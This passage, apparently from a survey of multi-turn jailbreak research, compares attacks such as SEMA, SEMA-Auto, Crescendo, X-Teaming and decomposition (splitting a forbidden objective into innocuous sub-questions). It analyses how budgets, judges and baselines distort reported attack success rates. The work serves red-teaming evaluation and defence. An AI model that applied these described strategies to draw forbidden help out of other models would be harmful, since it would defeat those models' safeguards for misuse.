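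The methods also combined their answers separately, and the combining model could fill gaps from its own knowledge. This matters because the attacker model could already fulfil many of the HarmBench objectives without any target. To isolate the value of replanning, a tester could give both sets of answers to the same combining model with the same instructions, including one to add nothing.

### The case for writing everything in advance

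Feng and colleagues give two reasons for using fixed plans. First, they are easier to learn. An attacker that reads replies has to learn what to do after every reply the target might give, and the number of possible conversations multiplies with each turn. An attacker that ignores replies only has to find good sequences of messages. Second, it can write many sequences at once, without waiting for the target to reply.

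The second reason is what they call *intent drift*. A target may steer an early question towards a safer subject, and an attacker that follows the reply may never return to its objective. For example, the office assistant might answer a question about catering with advice on healthy lunches, and the attacker might then use its remaining messages to discuss lunch. A fixed plan cannot drift like this because the assistant's answer does not affect the next question.

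SEMA's attacker does learn from a target, but only during training. Feng and colleagues first train it to produce well-formed plans without refusing. A program then runs each plan against a practice target and rewards the attacker for the last reply:

$$\text{reward} = \text{alignment} \times \frac{\text{risk} + \text{detail}}{2}.$$

All three terms run from 0 to 1. Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original objective, risk measures how harmful it is, and detail measures how specific it is. If the objective is to find out the party date, a full account of the office's summer picnic would score high on detail but close to 0 on alignment, and its reward would also be close to 0.

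On AdvBench, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1% of objectives across three targets, with one attempt per objective, well above the best earlier method in the comparison. Some of the methods it beat adapted to the target's replies, so adapting does not guarantee a better attack. But those methods followed strategies written by people, while SEMA's attacker learned its own through training. The comparison therefore does not show how much of SEMA's lead came from its learned strategies and how much came from planning in advance.

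### A trained attacker that reads the replies

Comparing SEMA with its successor, SEMA-Auto (Feng et al., October 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of reading replies. Both train the attacker against a practice target, but SEMA-Auto's attacker reads each reply before writing its next message. It also detects when it has succeeded and should stop, so it uses no judge during the attack. This avoids one of the problems in the CKA-Agent comparison.

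Learning when to stop turned out to be difficult. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards conversations that do better than others, the attacker soon fell into one of two habits. It either stopped after its first message every time or never stopped at all. Feng and colleagues explain that the right decision depends on whether the latest reply fulfilled the objective, and not on how one conversation compares with another. They therefore trained the two skills with separate signals:

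$$\text{total loss} = \text{attack loss} + \alpha \times \text{stopping loss}.$$

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the stopping decision. The stopping loss compares each decision with a label based on the latest reply's score. Including it raised the attacker's accuracy at recognising successes and failures from 0.60 to as high as 0.92. Guessing would give 0.50.

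Feng and colleagues still used fixed plans in training. They needed example conversations before the reinforcement learning, but the untrained attacker tended to drift when it wrote them one reply at a time. So they had it write whole plans in advance, ran the plans, and added the correct stopping decisions afterwards.

For the main comparison, both attackers trained on AdvBench objectives against one target, Llama 3.1 8B. Feng and colleagues then measured success on HarmBench in two ways. One counts only the last reply in the conversation, and the other counts a success in any of the first ten replies.

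| Target | SEMA, last reply | SEMA-Auto, last reply | SEMA, any reply | SEMA-Auto, any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.4% | 95.6% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.5% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.4% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 74.8% |
| Average | 67.4% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 88.8% |

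When only the last reply was counted, SEMA-Auto led SEMA by 15 points on average. Its lead was smallest on Llama 3.1 8B, the target both attackers had trained against, and largest on DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 23 points. On AdvBench, SEMA was slightly ahead against Llama 3.1 8B, with 79.0% to SEMA-Auto's 77.5%. This may be because a trained attacker can build its target's usual reactions into a fixed plan, so reading the replies helps most when an unfamiliar target reacts differently.

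SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA shrinks to 5 points when any reply can count as a success. On AdvBench, its 8-point lead becomes a deficit of nearly 2, with an average of 87.0% against SEMA's 88.6%. SEMA always sends seven messages, so it can get the forbidden answer in the third reply and a refusal in the last. The stricter count treats this as a failure, even though the attacker already has the answer. SEMA-Auto's advantage under that count therefore comes more from stopping at the right time than from asking better questions.

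Counting a success in any reply is also biased, because it gives SEMA seven chances and SEMA-Auto fewer than four on average. When Feng and colleagues counted only the first three replies to each, SEMA-Auto had the higher success rate, at 86.2% to 75.3% on HarmBench and 85.1% to 82.2% on AdvBench. Adapting helped the attacker succeed sooner, and the fixed plan made up most of the difference by sending more messages.

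SEMA-Auto also used more messages when it needed them. Half of its successful conversations took no more than two turns, while failed ones averaged 5.5 turns on AdvBench and 7.6 on HarmBench. Its questions within a conversation also varied more than SEMA's. On a measure of how much an attacker's messages differ from one another, SEMA-Auto scored 0.36 on AdvBench and SEMA scored 0.22. If similar questions tend to fail for the same reasons, SEMA's later messages were less likely to work when its earlier ones had failed.

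### Training against the target

Neither attacker did well against more strongly protected models when trained only against Llama 3.1 8B. Feng and colleagues therefore trained new versions against each of four such models. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, counting the last reply. It has no GPT-6 Astra results for the attackers trained against Llama.

| Target | SEMA, trained on Llama | SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama | SEMA, trained on the target | SEMA-Auto, trained on the target |
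|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 7.5% | 10.1% | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 26.4% | 38.4% |

Practising on the target raised attackers' success rates by 36 to 70 points. For attackers that had practised, reading the replies added another 12 to 19 points. A fixed-plan attacker that had practised on the target was therefore much more dangerous than an adaptive one that hadn't. But practising requires many conversations with the target, which gives the provider a chance to notice.

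Reading the replies did not always help a trained attacker. TRACE, He and colleagues' method for giving more credit to useful turns, also reads the target's replies. Even after training against each of the four models, it did worse than SEMA on all of them, scoring 27.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8% against GPT-6 Astra. Access to the replies appears to matter less than how well an attacker has learned to use them.

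TRACE's results also illustrate the effect of consulting a judge during the attack. In the main comparison, TRACE averaged 53.5% on AdvBench, which it was trained on, and 67.9% on HarmBench, which was not in its training data. SEMA's average was 7 points lower on HarmBench than on AdvBench. Feng and colleagues point out that TRACE used the HarmBench judge to decide when to stop, and that the same judge scored its HarmBench results.

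The comparison between SEMA and SEMA-Auto is not perfectly controlled either, because SEMA's main attacker in the original experiments was a Llama model and SEMA-Auto's is a Qwen model. That difference may account for part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. With ten attempts per objective against GPT-oss-120B, the HarmBench judge scored SEMA-Auto at 99.4% and SEMA at 96.2%, a gap of about 3 points. A second judge scored the same test at 59.7% and 38.4%, a gap of about 21 points.

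## Attack success under equal budgets and judges

A published success rate depends on the attack, how many tries the attacker had, when it stopped, who judged the results and which objectives the tester chose. Two studies usually differ in several of these at once, so a tester who wants to compare planning methods has to hold the other conditions constant. When researchers did this for five well-known methods, the ranking changed almost completely.

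### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of unequal budgets. A study of a Llama 2 model reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival had only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent answers is 98%. The two rates are therefore not evidence that the new method was better, though it may have been.

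A different budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which fills in a fixed template, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. They tested both on Vicuna, an older open model. With one answer per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests, while the rewriting method succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When both had at most five answers, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting method 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting method's separate starting points from five to one, so the limit on answers may not be the only cause of the reversal. An equal number of answers also doesn't mean equal effort, because the rewriting method needs a language model to write and check each new version.

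The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same study, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 attempts (96.0%) by a machine translation attack as successes, while a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions counted four (2.7%). The change of judge moved the attack from first to last among eight. The researchers read 50 of the attack's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

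The judges differed in which kinds of answer they accepted, not just in how strict they were, so no single correction would make their rates match. A third judge, a trained classifier, accepted 94 of the translation attack's 150 results but none of DeepInception's, 56 of which the StrongREJECT-style judge had accepted.

Using the same judge for every test does not solve the problem, because a judge can make different mistakes with different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as

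$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts.

Suppose two office assistants each give away the party date in half of all tests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. For the first assistant, the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the expected measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the expected rate is 60%. The second assistant looks less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering as harmful but rarely made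 that error with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such errors on a larger scale. The researchers ran five attacks against four open models, collected human labels for 6,642 answers, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four widely used automated judges, including HarmBench's. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

That result covers only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, because people labelled no others. The sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so it does not show that the judges are wrong about half of all answers. But the doubtful answers that remained are the ones that determine a success rate. The study also found that attacks which try many versions of a request benefit more than others from the judge's false positives, and one of the five attacks made up to 10,000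 tries per request.

The last difference is in the requests tested. Chouldechova and colleagues had repeated 160 requests against Llama 2, taken from a collection based on companies' usage policies. When they checked these requests, they found that of the ten in the political category, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Asked once, without a jailbreak, requests from the collection succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the target. A 60% success rate on such a collection is therefore a much smaller achievement than 60% on requests that the target always refuses when asked plainly.

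### Five methods in one test

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from DAMON's developers) built MT-JailBench to remove these differences. It divides every attack into five modules: the judge, the general strategy, the part that writes questions, the part that rewrites a failed question, and the flow control, which determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. Each module can be swapped for another method's version.

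Five methods used the same attacker model on 159 HarmBench objectives. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Strategy | When it writes its questions | Its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | One, gradual escalation | During the conversation | Five-point scale |
| X-Teaming | A list, one per run | During the conversation | Five-point scale |
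| ActorBreaker | Several, one per run | Before the conversation | Five-point scale |
| Chain of Attack | One, a chain of related questions | Before the conversation | Yes or no |
| Foot-in-the-Door | One, small steps towards the objective | Before the conversation | Yes or no |

None of the five methods follows a strictly fixed plan, because even the three that write their questions beforehand can change a question after a bad reply.

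### A smaller budget

Zhang and colleagues first gave each method roughly the resources its developers had intended, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target per objective. They then allowed every method at most ten exchanges and no restarts. A conversation could have up to five turns in both settings.

With a smaller budget, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o and by 20 to 36 percentage points on the other targets. X-Teaming lost 16 to 31 points, Chain of Attack lost 12 to 35, and Foot-in-the-Door lost less than 8 on every target. Crescendo's rate changed by at most about 5 points and rose on three of the four targets. A smaller budget is unlikely to improve an attack, so Crescendo's 5-point rise on GPT-4o is probably due to chance and roughly indicates how much these rates vary from run to run.

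ActorBreaker's success rate fell most because the method relies on restarts. The large budget allowed five separate series of questions, while the small one allowed only one. If one series succeeds 30.8% of the time and all objectives are equally hard, at least one of five independent series would succeed on $1 - 0.692^5$, or 84%, of objectives. The actual rate of 64.8% is lower, as expected when some objectives are harder than others. More tries alone could therefore have produced ActorBreaker's extra 34 points, without any learning from failures.

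All five methods had the same small budget, but it suited some better than others. Ten exchanges would have been enough for two complete five-turn series, but restarts were banned. If each method could have used its ten exchanges as it liked, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming might have lost less. The budget also counted only exchanges with the target, so it did not include the several extra calls X-Teaming makes to a language model every time it rewrites a question.

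### A stricter judge

Next, Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if three judges all accepted it. Two were the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the third was the five-point judge that the other methods use. On GPT-5, this reduced Chain of Attack's rate with the large budget from 81.1% to 20.8%. The full results for GPT-5 show how the two controls work together:

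| Method | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last under the original conditions to second under the equal ones, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last. Foot-in-the-Door's own judge accepted more than twice as many of its results as the Chain of Attack judge did, although the two judges were about equally lenient with other methods. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may fit that attack too closely and inflate its success rate.

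The three judges are not fully independent, because all of them are GPT-4o with different written instructions. If one misjudges an answer, the other two may make the same mistake. GPT-4o was also one of the four targets, so in those tests it judged its own answers.

Requiring three judges to agree can also make the measured success rate too low. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of failed attacks and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones, and their errors are independent. The three judges would all accept only one failed attack in a thousand, but at least one would reject $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, of the successful ones. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate would be about 36%.

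This standard probably hurts methods whose own judge is lenient more than it hurts others. Such a method stops once its judge marks a response as a success. If the other two judges reject that response, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the attacker may have had enough messages left to get a better one. Chain of Attack might have done better on GPT-5 with a strict judge guiding it from the start. Its low success rate is a fair measure of the method as designed, but not necessarily of how well it writes questions.

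### The ranking with both controls

With ten exchanges and three judges, X-Teaming led on GPT-5 and Crescendo on the other three targets.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | Foot-in-the-Door | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
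| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |

The order of the first two attacks, X-Teaming and Crescendo, is uncertain. On GPT-5, X-Teaming succeeded on about 40 of the 159 objectives and Crescendo on about 29, and on the other targets they differed by 7 to 12 objectives. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size on any one target, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error. The gap separating these two from ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door is large enough on most targets to be real.

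The ranking also depends on the budget. With 50 exchanges and the same three judges, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four targets, with average success rates of 62% and 50%. Judging which attack is more dangerous therefore requires specifying how many messages a real attacker could send.

### What the comparison says about planning

Crescendo and X-Teaming are the only two of the five methods that write each question in response to the conversation so far. Under equal conditions, Crescendo succeeded on 49% of objectives and X-Teaming on 46%, averaged over the four targets. The other three, which prepare their questions beforehand, succeeded on 17% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues think Crescendo and X-Teaming may succeed more often because they make better use of the target's replies.

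That is evidence that reading the replies helps, but it doesn't show whether revising the plan does. The small budget limited X-Teaming to one strategy, and Crescendo never has more than one. Both therefore used fixed strategies, the middle of the three kinds of planning, and the test included no method that rewrites its remaining steps as CKA-Agent does.

X-Teaming led under the large budget, where it could try ten strategies and start over ten times, while Crescendo could only retry questions within one conversation. When Zhang and colleagues let both methods make up to 15 complete runs, Crescendo succeeded sooner with its single strategy, and the two reached about the same final success rate. This suggests that the chance to start over helped X-Teaming more than its variety of strategies did.

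The strategies may also have varied less in practice than their descriptions suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the questions from different runs were (1 means identical). With GPT-4o as the target, X-Teaming's opening questions were slightly more varied than Crescendo's, with an average similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.81. Over whole conversations, the averages were 0.81 for X-Teaming and 0.82 for Crescendo. Different plans may have led to similar questions.

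Five methods are too few to identify what makes an attack succeed, because they differ in several ways at once. The two most successful methods write their questions during the conversation, but they also use the stricter five-point judge. ActorBreaker uses that judge too and did badly, so the judge isn't sufficient for success. It could still be necessary, because no method in the test combined questions written during the conversation with a lenient judge. The methods also use different instructions for writing questions, and Crescendo's may be better.

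Swapping modules between methods avoids part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the target, and replaced one module at a time with another method's version. Replacing the module that writes the questions lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the one that rewrites failed questions or the one that controls the flow made less difference. An attack they assembled from parts of the two leading methods did better than both on 19 of 21 targets.

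Even so, replacing the question-writing module changes both the kind of questions asked and whether the attacker has read the replies when it writes them. A direct test would have Crescendo's module write all its questions beforehand in one condition and during the conversation in the other. The comparison of SEMA with SEMA-Auto comes closer to this than anything in MT-JailBench. Zhang and colleagues also had to simplify several modules to make them compatible, and they chose the best version of each module before changing the next. They tried at most 13 of the 125 possible combinations of the three modules, so they could have missed modules that work well only with each other.

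### Cisco's test of 15 proprietary models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% for single-message attacks to 24.68% for multi-turn attacks, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Conley and Chang conclude that a low single-message rate is a poor predictor of how well a model resists attacks in a longer conversation.

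The comparison between models is reasonably fair. Cisco states that it tested all 15 with the same software and prompt collections, using 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model. The comparison between single messages and conversations is less fair, because each single-message prompt counted as one try, while a multi-turn attacker could adapt over several messages. Without a resampling baseline, we cannot tell how much of GPT-5.4's 22-point increase repetition alone would have produced.

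The results for the three Amazon models suggest that the two tests also differed in other ways. Attacks on these models succeeded 26 to 35 percentage points less often in conversations than with single messages. For Nova 2 Lite, the rates were 7.89% and 34.05%. An attacker who may send several messages can begin with the best single one, so a good multi-turn attacker should do at least as well on the same objectives. Either Cisco's multi-turn attacker did not send single messages that would have worked, or the two collections contained different requests. Conley and Chang chose some of the prompts because they had a high success rate, and selecting prompts differently for the two collections could shift the gap in either direction.

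The multi-turn figures also count attacks instead of objectives or conversations, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% could therefore mean that anywhere from about 11% of its conversations contained a success, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if no conversation had more than one. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as though every attack were independent, but attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together, so the true margins are probably wider.

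Conley and Chang took the success and failure labels from Cisco's existing dataset and did not recheck them. They do not report how much of the judging was human and how much was automated, or how often judges agreed. If the judge was more lenient with one company's style of answer, that would look like a difference in safety, as with the two office assistants.

Cisco also sells security products for AI systems. In its summary of the results, it argues that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring, and mentions that the findings inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest makes the missing information about the judging more important, since outsiders cannot check the labels, but it is no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

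Some differences are too large for these doubts to explain easily. Grok 4.1 Fast failed against 88.30% of multi-turn attacks in its ordinary mode and 43.47% with reasoning switched on. The model and the prompts were the same, so a judge would have to treat the two modes very differently to create a gap of 45 points. But the failure rates of Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.53%) are too close to rank the two models.

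The test compared five types of multi-turn strategy, including splitting an objective into parts. Average success rates across all models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for the most successful type. Within each type, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the choice of target mattered far more than the choice of strategy in this collection.

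People can also repeat a success rate without the conditions under which it was measured. The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) adds that success rates "hit 88%". If this figure is the 88.30% from the May report, it is the rate for one model in one mode, across requests on every topic in the collection.

### What a test report has to state

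Readers can interpret a success rate only if the report describes the conditions that produced it. The recommendations of Nguyen, Chouldechova, Zhang and their colleagues overlap a great deal, and together they call for the following information:

- The objectives, how the testers chose them, and how often the target fulfils them when asked plainly.
- The unit that the rate counts. This can be a message, a conversation or an objective, and the report should make clear whether one success among several tries is enough.
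- The full budget, including retries, restarts and abandoned branches, along with the rule for stopping. Calls to the attacker model and other tools belong here too.
- The exact version and settings of the target, and which guardrails were on. Grok's two modes show how much one setting can matter.
- The judge's model, instructions and threshold, and whether it saw the answer alone or the whole conversation. If the same judge also guided the attack, readers need to know.
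- The judge's error rates compared with human labels, separately for each target and each method. One overall accuracy figure would not have revealed the difference between the two office assistants.
- The success rate of the plain request with the same budget, and how much the results vary when the testers repeat the whole experiment.

Reporting success at several budgets is more informative than reporting it at one, because readers can look up the success rate for the number of messages a real attacker might send. Ulurmak and Kurban add that testers should fix these budgets in advance. Otherwise, they could run the test first and publish the budget at which their method looks best.

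For the tester with 40 secret party dates, a short report could meet most of these requirements. The attacker obtained 14 dates (35%, 95% confidence interval about 22% to 50%) within ten messages per date, counting retries and restarts, and six within three messages. Asking the plain question ten times per date obtained nine dates. The judge knew the true dates, read whole conversations and took no part in the attack. Two people checked all 40 verdicts and disagreed with one. The method obtained five more dates than simple repetition, a difference small enough to be chance.

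## How much of a success comes from the target model

In a decomposition test, the attacker model writes the sub-questions, collects the target's answers and assembles the final text. The judge grades that text, which may contain a lot that the attacker model already knew. A high success rate can therefore come from a target with weak safeguards, a knowledgeable attacker, or both. The *target contribution* is the part of a success that the attacker model could not have produced without the target.

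In the extreme case Jones and colleagues describe, an attacker that can already produce the forbidden output can "misuse" any model by having it copy that output. In the office example, an attacker that has seen the party invitation could ask the assistant to repeat "Thursday 18 June". A judge that only checks for the date would record a success, although the assistant revealed nothing.

### Two baselines for two questions

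Testers often compare an attack's results with those of the plain request. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, interprets the attack success rate alongside the rate of unsafe answers to unmodified requests. This comparison shows how much the attack method adds, but testers have to run the attacker without the target model to measure the target's contribution.

Brown and colleagues call the second difference misuse uplift:

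$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

Here $T$ is a set of tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share that the attacker completes with the target's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the attacker's own weak model completes when asked directly.

Suppose a tester tries to extract 40 secret party dates from an assistant. The plain question obtains 2 of them and the attack obtains 30, a success rate of 75%. However, the attacker model has seen old invitations and can name 24 of the dates without asking the assistant. The attack gained 70 percentage points over the plain question, but only 6 dates, or 15 percentage points, came from the assistant.

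### The knowledge paradox

Wei and colleagues, who developed CKA-Agent, argue that fixed decompositions suffer from a "fundamental paradox". Their argument has three premises:

1. To split a specialist objective correctly, an attacker has to know which facts it depends on and how they fit together.
2. An attacker who knows this can fulfil the objective without the target.
3. An attacker who does not know this cannot write the right questions.

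If all three are true, a fixed split is either unnecessary or ineffective.

The second premise is the weakest, because splitting a problem can take less knowledge than answering the parts, as it did in the office party example. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference on harmless problems. One model split each problem and another answered it, using GPT-3.5 and a much smaller model, Vicuna 13B. The researchers also trained versions of Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5 at either splitting or answering. The table gives scores out of 100.

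| Splits the problem | Answers it | Arithmetic | Reading | Two-part questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Scores dropped 2 to 9 points when the small model split the problems and 22 to 37 points when it answered them. Training removed most of the first loss but reduced the second only for arithmetic.

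These problems are easier to split than a specialist objective, because the sub-questions usually follow from the problem's wording. In chemistry, an attacker may have to know that a step exists before asking about it, so the first premise still partly holds. Wu and colleagues also saw no gain from writing each sub-question after reading the previous answer, but their sub-questions rarely depended on one another, and they did not test a target that refused.

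The third premise is also too strong. An attacker that is unsure which facts matter can ask about more of them than it needs. It can also ask the target for an overview of the subject and base its next questions on the reply, which is how CKA-Agent is meant to escape the paradox. The paradox therefore applies only where splitting an objective takes nearly as much knowledge as fulfilling it, and finding out how often that happens takes experiments.

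### The attacker alone on 126 objectives

Wei and colleagues had their attacker model answer the same 126 HarmBench objectives without the target model, and compared its result on each objective with CKA-Agent's.

| Target | Both succeeded | Only CKA-Agent | Only the attacker alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 96 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
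| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 26 | 3 | 2 |

The attacker alone succeeded on 98 objectives (78%) in every row, presumably because each row uses the same answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, the full system succeeded on 121 (96%). It succeeded on 26 objectives where the attacker alone failed and failed on three where the attacker alone succeeded, a net gain of 23 objectives, or 18 percentage points. The gain would be 95 points if measured against the plain request, which succeeded on one objective.

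About four-fifths of the successes against Claude Haiku 4.5 were therefore on objectives that the attacker model could have fulfilled alone. These successes still show that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions that served a forbidden purpose, but someone with the attacker model would not have needed those answers.

The other 26 successes are better evidence that the target contributed. The attacker alone failed on 28 objectives, and CKA-Agent succeeded on 26 of them, or 93%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the target is an indispensable source of knowledge.

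Some of this gain could have come from retries, since CKA-Agent could make up to five attempts and stop when the judge accepted one. If the attacker alone had only one try per objective, it may have failed on some of the 28 by bad luck. Suppose a new try would have a 40% chance of success on half of them. Five tries would then succeed at least once on $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%, of those 14 objectives, which is about 13 successes. That would account for half of the 26 without any help from the target.

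The search itself may also help, because a model sometimes answers better when it works through a problem in steps. A fairer control would run the whole CKA-Agent search with the attacker model answering its own sub-questions. Jones and colleagues used a similar control for their programming tasks, where splitting a task without a stronger model barely helped or made results worse. CKA-Agent's search is more elaborate, so that finding might not apply to it.

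### Equal totals can hide different successes

The fixed split that Wei's group compared with CKA-Agent succeeded on 99 of the same 126 objectives (78.6%) against Claude Haiku 4.5, one more than the attacker alone. Against GPT-oss-120B, it succeeded on 96, two fewer than the attacker alone. At first sight, the fixed split gained almost nothing from querying either target.

However, similar totals do not prove that the two methods succeeded on the same objectives. The attacker alone succeeded on 98 objectives and failed on 28. The fixed split succeeded on 99, which could include anywhere from 1 to all 28 of the objectives that the attacker alone failed on.

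If the fixed split succeeded on only one of the 28 objectives that the attacker failed on by itself, the paradox held for this test, and the fixed split was almost entirely redundant. If it succeeded on all 28, Claude Haiku 4.5 may have supplied the missing knowledge every time. The fixed split would then have failed on 27 objectives that the attacker could have fulfilled by itself, perhaps because of refusals or because it combined the answers badly. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, the fixed split would be expected to succeed on about 22 of the 28.

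The comparison between fixed and adaptive plans has the same gap. Of the 28 objectives where the attacker needed help, CKA-Agent succeeded on 26, but the number for the fixed split is unknown, so replanning may have obtained far more knowledge from the target or no more at all. Results for each objective would settle this.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) make a similar point about the settings of a single attack in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. The success rate of the best setting does not show which cases it misses that other settings would catch, so they propose also reporting a measure called Union Coverage.

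### Questions that the attacker cannot answer

Wei and colleagues call for benchmarks that leave out every question the attacker can answer alone. Brown and colleagues built one, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which also tests ways of detecting such attacks. They found HarmBench unsuitable for measuring uplift because most of the models they tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on its cybercrime and its chemical and biological tasks with a simple jailbreak.

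They started from WMDP, a public collection of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and produced new questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote the WMDP questions to make them more harmful and more difficult.
2. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) agreed on the answer, which became the official one.
3. They then kept only questions that safety-trained Claude models refused.
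4. Finally, they kept only those that weak models answered wrongly in at least four of five runs.

The 50 biology questions that remained were at most about 1% of the candidates. The researchers also made a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, where the uplift was smaller.

In the main test, each attack could send the target 12 messages per question. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. The last column is for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that was trained to split questions better and allowed to ask more sub-questions.

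| Target | Plain question | PAIR | Crescendo | Splitting | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 46.0% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest lead over PAIR and Crescendo on GPT-5, but both did better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

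To find the target's contribution, the last column has to be compared with what Qwen2.5-7B can do by itself. When it wrote the sub-questions, answered them and combined the answers without a stronger model, it scored between 28% and 33%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 30% as the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from the smallest gain to the largest:

| Target | Gain over the plain question | Gain over the attacker alone |
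|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 points | 21 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 points | 52 points |

Splitting the questions made the most difference on GPT-5, but the attacker got more help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set contains only 50 questions, so a different selection could easily change any of these success rates by several percentage points.

The scoring also favours splitting over the other attacks. A refusal counts as a wrong answer for PAIR, while the splitting attacker's own weak model always chooses a final answer. A real attacker using PAIR could guess after a refusal. If GPT-5 answered 13.3% of the questions correctly under PAIR and refused the rest, guessing would raise PAIR's score to 13.3 + 0.25 × 86.7, or 35%. The basic splitting attack would then lead PAIR by 10 points instead of 32.

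### What training the splitter shows

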